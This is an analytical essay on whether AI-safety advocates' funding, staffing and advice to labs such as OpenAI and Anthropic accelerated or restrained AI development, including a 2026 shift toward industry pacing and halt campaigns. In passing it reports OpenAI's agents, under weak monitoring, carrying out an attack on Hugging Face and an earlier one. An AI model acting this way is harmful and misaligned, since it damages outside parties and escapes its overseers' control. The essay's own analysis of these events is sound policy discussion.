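Scott Alexander parodied a "fossil fuel community" in a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, where he also wrote that safety advocates had started the best AI companies out of concern for safety. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers in one place, where careful people could check their work without racing anyone.

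In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) traces OpenAI to a Future of Life Institute conference where Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety. Within months, both had helped found the company. Alexander thought its creation probably started a race with DeepMind. In 2021, Dario Amodei and others who distrusted Sam Altman left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which added another competitor.

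The founders discussed their fears publicly at the time, so those fears are well documented. It is harder to show that they sped up AI development, since ambitious people also start companies for other reasons. There is better evidence about what some of the founders did next.

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, argues that Anthropic's founders were "moderate accelerationists" from the start. His main example is GPT-3, the language model Amodei's team built at OpenAI. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of the company, which Ellen quotes, Amodei wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei wanted OpenAI to build larger models as fast as possible but delay their release to give careful people time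 to make them safe. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, apparently against his wishes, and researchers at Google and Meta were soon asking their managers for the resources to catch up.

Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. He points out that Google's executives refused to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao adds that no Chinese team could have raised a billion dollars for a technology whose uses it couldn't describe.

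A few years is probably too high an estimate. Google published PaLM, a model three times the size of GPT-3, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, so its executives can't have been that reluctant. But PaLM came after GPT-3, so it doesn't prove that Google would have built such a model unprompted. Microsoft's research is better evidence because it predates GPT-3. In February 2020, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 11 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-2 had a year earlier. At that rate of growth, other companies would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion about eight months after OpenAI did. But GPT-2 had also helped start that growth, so the real effect may have been larger.

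Investment in computing power was growing before GPT-3. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. Reformists can cite this as evidence that the race would have happened anyway. However, the largest run on OpenAI's list was by DeepMind, which people worried about AI had helped to found and fund, so we can't infer from the trend what would have happened without them.

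Some people at OpenAI also argued that moving early made AI safer, because if researchers held back while chips improved, they might later make a sudden and much more disruptive leap. Paul Christiano, who worked there at the time, thinks in hindsight that this effect was real, and guesses that it outweighed all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Ellen replies that when a lab buys more chips, manufacturers also make more of them, so an early start doesn't just use up a fixed stock. He also notes that a reckless company could give the same excuse for racing.

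### Early money

The payments are documented. Landau-Taylor writes that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, also invested early in DeepMind. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. The table compares what safety-minded funders provided with what commercial investors paid later. FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers.

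| Year | Lab | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft | $1 billion |
| 2022 | Anthropic | FTX | $500 million |
| 2023–2024 | Anthropic | Amazon | $8 billion |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Stock-market investors | $81 billion |

Open Philanthropy's grant was small beside Microsoft's investment, but it made up more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI says it received in donations as a charity. Without the grant, Musk and other rich donors might have given the money instead. The grant also bought some influence over OpenAI. Helen Toner, who later took over Karnofsky's board seat, voted to dismiss Altman, but the directors' attempt to remove him failed.

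The case that engagement sped up the race is stronger for Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten reports that most of a $580 million funding round came from rationalists and effective altruists whom the company had convinced with its emphasis on safety. Amazon and Google were willing to invest once Anthropic had a product, but the early investors had already paid for much of the work. Anthropic might not have reached the frontier without their money. Whether the race would then have been slower depends on what its researchers would have done elsewhere.

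### Career advice and the pull of Anthropic

From 2015, organisers of effective altruism conferences invited the leaders of AI labs to speak and recruit. Landau-Taylor describes a pipeline that supplied "a substantial fraction of the top research talent" for the labs. The movement's leaders fully backed the pipeline until 2022, when prominent safety advocates began to criticise the labs publicly. The recruiting then became contentious but continued, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours was still recommending jobs at Anthropic in 2025.

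The advice clearly existed, but Landau-Taylor doesn't count the people who followed it. An outsider can only guess how much the advice sped up AI without knowing how many people joined the labs, how many of them worked on making models more capable, and whether the labs could have hired someone nearly as good instead. The last question probably mattered more in 2016, when few people wanted to work on human-level AI, than after ChatGPT made the field famous.

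In April 2026 Lawrence Chan judged that Anthropic employed the majority of AI safety researchers, weighted by skill. In 2024, by his estimate, it had the largest share but less than half. He regretted that the community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic." He didn't think the concentration was necessarily bad, since a successful Anthropic could use safer but less competitive methods. But if the company was wrong about an important question, or let profit or status bias its reasoning, most of the field would share the mistake.

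One reader called Chan's remark about independence an exaggeration, because many safety organisations aren't part of Anthropic. The reader thought Chan should have written that too many of them were friendly towards the company, if that was what he meant. Another reader found the claim plausible for technical research but false for policy, forecasting and public opinion. The second reader seems right, given the number of campaigners and policy groups in the record.

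Chan's majority also depends on how he weighs researchers' skill, which nobody has measured. Suppose Anthropic employs 300 of 1,000 safety researchers (invented figures). Its weighted share is 46% (600 of 1,300) if each counts twice as much as a researcher elsewhere, and 56% (900 of 1,600) if each counts three times as much.

Researchers have a good reason to want to be at the frontier. Anthropic's founders argued that many dangers would appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One of Chan's readers agreed that small models lack most of the interesting or worrying behaviour, and added that outsiders risk repeating work that the labs haven't published. However, researchers can study a frontier model without helping to build its successor, as METR and Redwood Research have done. The argument therefore justifies access to the best models,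 but it doesn't justify a company that competes to build them unless the other companies would refuse that access.

### Safety methods that improved the product

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike, Tom Brown (later a co-founder of Anthropic) and colleagues published a method for training AI on human judgements. A person compares two short clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second system learns to predict these choices and scores the AI's behaviour accordingly, and the AI practises to earn high scores. In their experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, people had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did.

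The researchers wanted a way to teach AI goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Answering a customer's question helpfully is one such goal. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT used the same approach later that year.

This experiment is the best evidence that safety research helped make AI commercially valuable, because it compared models with and without the method. Human feedback was also part of Amodei's reason for building larger language models. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values."

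The experiment doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to find something similar. Christiano has argued that the method did little harm. Ellen disagrees, but one of his arguments supports Christiano's view. Ellen writes that safety researchers deserve little credit for training models to avoid offensive or dangerous answers, because any company would probably have done so to meet the demands of customers and regulators. If so, companies would also have had a reason to develop such training without those researchers, who therefore deserve less blame for making the products useful.

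### A reputation for safety

Ellen also thinks safety researchers made the labs respectable. He argues that if enthusiasts at Meta had built GPT-3, people who feared AI would have known to oppose them, but these people hesitated because trusted colleagues built it. Oliver Habryka's account of the assurances he heard from Anthropic's staff supports this, as does the money the company's early investors gave it. But the hesitation sped up AI only if the opposition it prevented would have succeeded, and there is very little evidence that it would have.

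On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considered what would have happened if safety advocates had turned against the labs in 2022. He expected shaming to hurt mainly the companies capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether people would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and found the case for hostility "pretty slim". He admitted that he had made up the dates and that a thirty-year gap might change the answer.

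His conclusion depends on how much safer the leading labs are. Suppose a careless company runs a risk of catastrophe 10 percentage points higher than a careful one, and each extra year of research cuts the risk by 2 points (both figures are invented). It would take five more years of research to make up for the carelessness. Someone who thinks no company can build superintelligence safely will see little difference between careful and careless companies and prefer the later date.

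Landau-Taylor's objection extends beyond work with the labs. He argues that warnings about superintelligence persuaded entrepreneurs that it was possible and enormously powerful, and inspired them to build it. He writes that when he asked two leaders of the movement about this danger in 2013, both agreed that their campaign might make things worse, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. He now expects governments that hear the same warnings to develop AI for military use.

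This argument applies to abolitionists as well as reformists, since abolitionists also warn everyone that superintelligence would be enormously powerful. Yudkowsky's writing inspired some of OpenAI's founders, although he didn't work for a lab. Landau-Taylor himself opposes a pause and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years believed that it had promised not to push AI forward. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, thought this was an explicit policy, and Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, reportedly had the same impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern discussed it with Amodei in October 2022 and understood the promise to be more limited, with Anthropic building models at or beyond the frontier for research but releasing only its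 second-best ones.

Anthropic's public statement of March 2023 was weaker. The company wrote that it generally didn't publish research on capabilities because it did not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and begun offering it publicly once the gap between Claude and other companies' models had narrowed. Nothing in those passages ruled out releasing the world's best model later. The following month, TechCrunch obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day.

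In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Asked about Moskovitz's understanding that the company would avoid doing so, some employees replied that it had never explicitly committed to this and had only generally tried to do it. Critics suggested that investors had heard what they wanted to hear, or that Amodei had been deliberately ambiguous or dishonest.

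Three people have similar memories, so Amodei very likely gave this impression. Without his exact words, nobody can tell whether he made a promise, and Gwern's version would have allowed much of what Anthropic did internally. But Anthropic was raising money from people who cared about this point, so it had a duty to correct them if they were wrong and to tell them if its plans had changed.

Anthropic probably had only a modest influence on the pace of AI development until its models became among the best in the world. It held back Claude in 2022, and OpenAI started the boom with ChatGPT anyway. Even Ellen doesn't consider Anthropic's releases up to late 2024 major advances on what rivals already offered.

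### The race Anthropic now runs

Anthropic's position is very different today. *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion* (Chapman, 2026) reported that the company's revenue for the first half of the year was more than $16 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Investors then paid more than the company had first asked. It sold its shares at $83 each, valuing it at $1.5 trillion (*Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, Ortutay, 2026). On the first day of trading, its value briefly passed $2 trillion (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, CBS News, 2026), and the shares closed at just over $97 (*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, Stan, 2026).

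Anthropic's spending commitments matter more for the race than its share price. Ortutay reports that under contracts it has already signed, the company must pay $900 billion for infrastructure and computing power over the next several years, about 11 times what the share sale raised, and that it isn't yet profitable under standard accounting rules. Of the $900 billion, $70 billion is due within twelve months. Anthropic needs fast growth to meet these commitments, so a long slowdown would be far more dangerous for it than it would have been in 2022.

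AI itself is now helping to speed up the race. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is better evidence, though still uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. But it writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

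In its share sale documents, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version. She also explains why doubling the rate of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. In the worked example from Anthropic's policy, a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold instead of the usual threefold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

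Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their labour and those experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace requires nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that it requires four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. The two figures are notably close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's model is deliberately simple.

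Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. METR's two main figures, a doubling and an 80% share, imply roughly the same number, since 80% of a doubling in multiplicative terms is 2^0.8, or 1.74. With the same share, METR's low estimate of 1.3 would give about 1.2, and its high estimate of 3 would give 2.4. The 1.7 estimate therefore isn't independent confirmation of METR's finding.

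It still surprised the people who made it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speedup by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

Abolitionists can point out that this acceleration is happening at Anthropic, the lab that safety advocates did most to fund and staff. Anthropic may stand out partly because it let METR take measurements there. But its researchers' contribution to the current pace is much better documented than the effect of a grant or a conference in the 2010s.

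Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research. If his work on GPT-3 brought the whole sequence of models forward by a year, it might seem to have taken away the time he now wants back. He could answer that the models of 2020 were too weak for an extra year of alignment research to achieve much. That answer won't satisfy people who wanted the year for theory or for negotiating a treaty. It also implies that speed is more harmful now, because he believes researchers can learn from current models, and Anthropic is using those models to shorten the time left before more dangerous ones arrive.

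## How much of the labs' behaviour can be credited to engagement

The effect of engagement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The labs adopted safety frameworks and let in outside evaluators after safety advocates had spent years joining, advising, testing and funding them, but the labs might have done so anyway. The same reasoning applies to blame. If another company would soon have built something like GPT-3 anyway, safety advocates deserve only part of the blame for it.

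Anthropic's record alone can't show whether the company has reduced the overall risk from AI, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without it. Amodei nevertheless wrote in November 2026 that the idea behind Anthropic was to reduce that risk compared with a world without the company, and that its record validates the strategy.

### Other reasons for a lab to behave well

Labs would have reasons to be careful even if no safety advocate had ever joined them. Accidents frighten executives, and lawsuits and state investigations can make carelessness expensive. Many customers want a supplier they can trust. Kahn reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win over big business. The public can reward restraint too. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's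 app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands.

The prospect of regulation also changes what companies do, because a company that expects a law has good reason to help write it, regardless of who works there. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a plan to copy state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and then override the states' own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the plan came a day after a White House executive order on AI, in the week Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and alongside Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill.

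Two more causes are harder to separate from engagement. One is that labs compete for researchers, some of whom prefer a careful employer, possibly because safety advocates persuaded them to. The other is that some founders cared about safety before they had any staff. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Much of what Anthropic does is a result of engagement if he counts as a safety advocate who went into the industry, but if he counts as a founder with his own views, engagement gets credit only for what the advocates he hired added. Arguments about Anthropic's influence often depend on this unstated choice.

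### Estimating what would have happened

One way to estimate the effect of engagement is to compare labs that had a lot of it with labs that had little. Anthropic and OpenAI, which hired many safety advocates, usually score best on safety, and xAI scores near the bottom. But Anthropic's founders wanted both safety researchers and a safety policy, so their views could explain both. Elon Musk also feared AI, yet xAI got an F. This suggests that a worried founder isn't enough, but xAI is only one company, and Musk's worries may have been of a different kind.

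Comparing a lab with its own past avoids some of this problem. OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024 and lost many of their members, while Altman stayed in charge. Its grade in the Future of Life Institute's index still rose from a D+ or lower in late 2024 to a C+ a year later, when it should have fallen if those people had been the main cause of the company's good conduct. The departures may have mattered less than they seemed to, or the grade may depend mostly on published documents, which a company can keep producing after its critics leave.

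Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei cites this as a case of rivals following Anthropic within a few months. But governments were pressing all the companies at the same time. About five weeks after Anthropic published, and just before the Bletchley summit, OpenAI announced that it was writing its own framework. DeepMind published days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published around the deadline that companies had accepted at Seoul. This timing supports the suggestion in Dubach's *Two Anthropics* that some of the similarity may come from large labs responding in parallel to similar pressure.

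The frameworks' contents are better evidence of influence than their dates. A government deadline can explain why a company published something that month, but not why so many companies chose the same design, with capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. METR had described that design in September 2023 and helped to develop it. Even if OpenAI never copied Anthropic, it may have drawn on the same outside advocates, in which case engagement would deserve the credit rather than Anthropic's example. Engagement probably shaped what the frameworks contain, though governments probably affected when the later ones appeared.

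Documents and testimony can sometimes show what caused a decision. The best example is the safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025. Its policy required them, the company cited the policy when it announced them, and Holden Karnofsky later said that Anthropic would not have built such strong defences against jailbreaks without the policy. Karnofsky had promoted policies of this kind for years, so he had reason to think well of them. Internal plans from before May 2025 that gave the policy as the reason for the work would be stronger evidence, because they would have been written without hindsight.

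The last approach is to ask who would otherwise have held the same job. If a safety researcher at a lab does 10 units of useful work a year and the next candidate would have done 8 (invented figures), the researcher adds only 2 units at the lab. The total effect could be higher or lower, depending on what the other candidate does instead.

In the 2023 debate over conditional pauses, a defender of the labs argued that campaigners benefit enormously from having lab leaders who admit that AI could kill everyone. Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the defender wrote, the leading companies would have been ones such as Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders would have called the risk science fiction. A critic replied that AI scientists began to worry when they saw impressive models, and would have worried at the same point whoever built them.

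Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that on the day lab employees published their statement on pacing in July 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected that preaching AI doom and centralising control was itself more dangerous, while his chief scientist signed the statement. This suggests that what a company's leadership says in public depends on who runs it, but also that senior researchers can fear the technology even at a company that safety advocates didn't found.

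### The race to the top

Amodei's account of influence is more specific than most. In his "Race to the Top", recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He writes that this almost always works once a few recruits have spoken up, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The mechanism is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and companies want to know why they lose them. But the evidence for it is one executive's recollection, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. A survey of people who turned down offers would help, particularly if it recorded what they told each company and what the company did next.

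Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that it can mislead rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, even if they are coming for the work or the shares. A rival that hears this praise from several of them may overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits. It would still copy the practices, which could be good for a while, but it would have reason to drop them once it found out that recruits didn't care.

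Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top. Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he does not think spreading them justifies the race to superintelligence. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei also concedes.

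Recruitment can't explain every case of a rival following Anthropic. Altman promised to host embedded evaluators on the same day as Amodei, long before any recruit could have raised the subject. Publicity is a much more likely explanation. Rivals have also declined to follow Anthropic on other matters. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight, including the one over military use. Rivals seem to copy easy or popular practices much more readily than ones that might lose them a large customer, as the weak form of the absorption prediction implies.

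Bad practices can spread the same way. In October 2024 Anthropic gave itself wider permission to lower its safeguards if a rival was reckless, and six months later OpenAI adopted a similar but narrower clause. If the dates are a reason to credit Anthropic with the spread of frameworks, they are also a reason to blame it for the spread of that exception.

### A worked example: the turn to pacing

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leaders of several labs went from racing to saying that the industry should slow down. The table lists the steps in this change, with a rough judgement of whether each would have happened if safety advocates had never worked in or with the labs.

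| Date | Step | Without engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a pause | Very unlikely |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face | Likely, if models were as capable by then |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish their statement | Unlikely in that form |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down | Very unlikely |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis respond favourably | Uncertain |

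Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic made that call in June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack can't have been the reason. Anthropic's stated reason was that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, which safety researchers had worried about for years. A company without such researchers might have noticed that its AI was writing most of its code and seen only a benefit.

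Engagement probably had little to do with the attack itself. Any company with capable agents and weak monitoring could have had a similar accident, and the victim could have made it public. Engagement might have prevented the attack if OpenAI's executives had listened to the employees who complained about monitoring. In that case, reformists would have had a success that almost nobody noticed, and the industry would have had one less reason to slow down.

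Engagement had more influence on how people interpreted the attack. METR and Redwood Research investigated it, and Amodei linked to METR's findings when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". Without outside investigators, he would have had to rely on a rival's account of its own failure.

Engagement has its best claim to credit for the employees' statement, and a hostile writer supplies much of the argument for that claim. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) traces the statement to two nonprofits that gave it organisational support, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a funder close to the movement. Wang calls the campaign premeditated. Some preparation is likely, since organisers would have found it hard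 to collect and verify more than 1,100 signatures in the week after the attack became public.

But Wang mostly documents friendships, jobs and donations, which don't show that anybody signed for bad reasons. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the nonprofits weren't working alone. And of the 20 names at the top of *Pacing the Frontier*, only three have job titles that mention safety, alignment or resilience. Most of the others lead research or help to run a company. Organisers could ask these people to sign, but something else must have persuaded them that the request was reasonable. As Huxiu's article points out, no core figures from the leading labs signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, which outsiders organised before any such attack. That call also asked for much more, so the attack may not fully explain the difference in who signed.

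The September endorsements are the hardest step to judge. Two of the three men had already shifted towards this position that summer. In July, Hassabis had proposed an American-led body that could slow the industry down if necessary, and on 29 July Altman had told reporters that AI companies would need to pace development as models grew more capable. Amodei's essay probably influenced the timing of their endorsements, and their decision to speak together, more than their beliefs. Musk had backed the 2023 call for a pause, but his company was missing from the July statement, so it's hard to say whether the essay changed his mind or only gave him an occasion to speak.

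Much else was happening that week. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, lists alarming stories from the preceding days, including Anthropic's report that people had tried to use its models for weapons work and news of an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents. Jacob Coxon had just resigned, and an election was close. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, puts many of the same events in order and concludes that Anthropic was marketing itself through fear. That order fits sincere alarm equally well, and a marketing plan is unlikely to have included an employee who quit and accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

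Engagement can deserve strong credit for one step without deserving strong credit for the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that the employees' statement was certain to appear with engagement and had a 20% chance of appearing without it. Suppose the chief executives would endorse pacing with probability 80% after such a statement, and with probability 50% without one, because of the attack and the politics. The chance of the endorsements is then 80% with engagement and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 56% without it. In this example, engagement raises the chance of the statement by 80 percentage points but the chance of the endorsements by only 24.

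That calculation assumes engagement worked only through the statement. Amodei wrote the essay that the others endorsed, so if he counts as part of engagement, the true effect was probably larger.

### Why credit needn't add up to 100%

An outcome is overdetermined if it has several causes, each enough on its own. Suppose that either the attack or pressure from employees would have led the labs to endorse pacing. The labs would then have endorsed it even if one of the two had been absent. Judged by what would have changed without it, neither cause deserves any credit, although the endorsements would not have happened without at least one of them. Supporters of each can truthfully say that their cause was enough, but if they each claim all the credit for that reason, the claims add up to 200%.

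The total can also reach 200% if the labs needed both the attack and the pressure. Taking away either would then have prevented the endorsements, so each gets 100% of the credit.

| How to assign credit to the attack and the pressure | Either was enough | Both were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| By what happens if we remove one | 0% each | 100% each |
| By whether it was enough alone | 100% each | 0% each |
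| By averaging over the orders in which the causes could arrive | 50% each | 50% each |

The last row uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The calculation adds the causes one at a time, credits whichever one changes the outcome, and averages the credit over every possible order. The shares always add up to 100%, which is useful for dividing a prize but less useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for more engagement, who needs to know what the extra money would change.

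Engagement seems to have mattered more for some of these events than for others. The attack was probably enough to make OpenAI pause some training, regardless of what its employees had signed. The industry-wide endorsements look closer to needing both the attack and engagement. The other labs did not join Anthropic's call in June, before the attack, and the attack alone might have led to better security at one company without any talk of slowing down the others.

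Engagement can deserve credit for bringing an outcome forward, even if it would have happened eventually. If AI progress has doubled in speed, endorsing a slowdown six months earlier is worth more now than it would have been in 2023.

### The same standard for blame

Reformists and abolitionists are both tempted to judge engagement's benefits and harms by different standards. A reformist might argue that safety frameworks would not exist without engagement but that GPT-3 would have been built anyway. An abolitionist might argue that GPT-3 depended on engagement but that safety frameworks would have appeared without it. Either could be right, but each needs evidence for both claims. The evidence that companies would soon have built bigger models is about as good as the evidence that governments would have demanded some kind of safety policy.

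A broken promise should also be judged against what would have happened without it. Anthropic's pledge to pause stood for 29 months. It probably led the company to build defences that are still in place, and it gave other companies and legislators something to copy. Those benefits kept some value after Anthropic withdrew the pledge. But some people who trusted the company because of the pledge might otherwise have opposed Anthropic or worked elsewhere. Comparing the pledge with one that Anthropic kept forever makes the company look worse, but only measures how much good the pledge could have done.

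Max Tegmark's criticism of the labs also rests on a counterfactual. After Anthropic rewrote its policy, he argued that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He may be right about the companies as a group, since Newsom would have found it harder to veto SB 1047 if OpenAI, Google and Meta had all supported it. It is much less clear that any single lab could have changed the result, and the race was well under way before the first framework appeared.

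### What the same people and money might have done elsewhere

So far the comparison has been with a world without engagement. In that world, the people and money involved would have gone to other work. Engagement can do some good and still be a mistake if another use of the same effort would have done more.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 could instead have paid for 200 researcher-years of independent work on AI safety or policy, assuming each researcher cost $150,000 a year. But the field was tiny then, and there might not have been enough good people to hire, so the real alternative may have been to save the money.

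The loss of people is probably larger, if Lawrence Chan is right that most of the field's talent now works at Anthropic. One critic of RSPs thinks the community should have put less effort into getting companies to adopt them and more into direct regulation and slowing AI down. A defender replied that this compares one narrow policy with a whole range of activities. The defender said that, in a like-for-like comparison, SB 53 and the EU code both contain much that resembles an RSP, while laws explicitly meant to slow AI down had got nowhere.

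That answer is partly fair, but it ignores how much effort went into each approach. If ten times as many people worked on frameworks as on a treaty, we would expect frameworks to achieve more, even if each person working on a treaty was more effective. The effect of adding one more person also matters more than the average effect per person. A lab with hundreds of safety researchers may gain little from another, while a small group that drafts treaties might gain a lot.

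Some people joined the labs for the salary or the research, and would otherwise have gone to another technology company, not into campaigning. Some of the money also exists only because the labs do, such as the $20 million Anthropic gave to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards. The alternatives given up matter most for people like Karnofsky, who had the contacts and experience to do something else about the same problem and might have spent those years campaigning for a law or a treaty.

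## What campaigns for a halt achieved over the same years

No frontier lab has stopped developing AI because of campaigns for a halt, and no country has passed a ban. That is a poor record if we judge the campaigns by their goal, as abolitionists judge the reformists. But most of the campaigns are small and recent, and they gained far more support in 2026 than in the three years before.

### Letters, a book and protests

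The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which more than 30,000 people signed, asked AI labs to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) recalls that Silicon Valley did not heed the call, and no government acted on it either. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July. Signing a petition takes about as little effort as signing a White House pledge, and it is equally weak evidence of what the signatory will do later.

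The institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by Marketing AI Institute. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and more than 100,000 members of the public. The statement was not binding, but it drew supporters from both ends of American politics, which is unusual for such a drastic demand.

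Polls suggest that many Americans support the demand. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on AI research, and 51% supported it while 25% opposed it. In the Future of Life Institute's own 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The questions differ too much to show a trend. Agreeing with a pollster is also easy, and politicians can't tell from either figure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

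Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a New York Times bestseller in September 2025. It probably reached many people who would never read a policy paper, but nobody has measured how many it persuaded. Governments are not negotiating the treaty the book calls for.

PauseAI, a mostly volunteer group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants AI development to stop, but its clearest results have come from embarrassing Google over a promise that reformists had obtained. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two months later, 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

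### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI asks legislators directly for a prohibition. ControlAI (2026) reports that it briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year with fewer than 15 staff, and that about half of the British ones later supported its campaign. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. It also reports that 30,000 people used its tools to send 160,000 messages to their representatives.

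These are ControlAI's own figures, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't. ControlAI describes the 110 British supporters as recognising superintelligence as a threat to national security, which is weaker than supporting a ban and doesn't show that they would vote for a halt.

Later requests were more demanding. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament (2026)). ControlAI then drafted a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. Such private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

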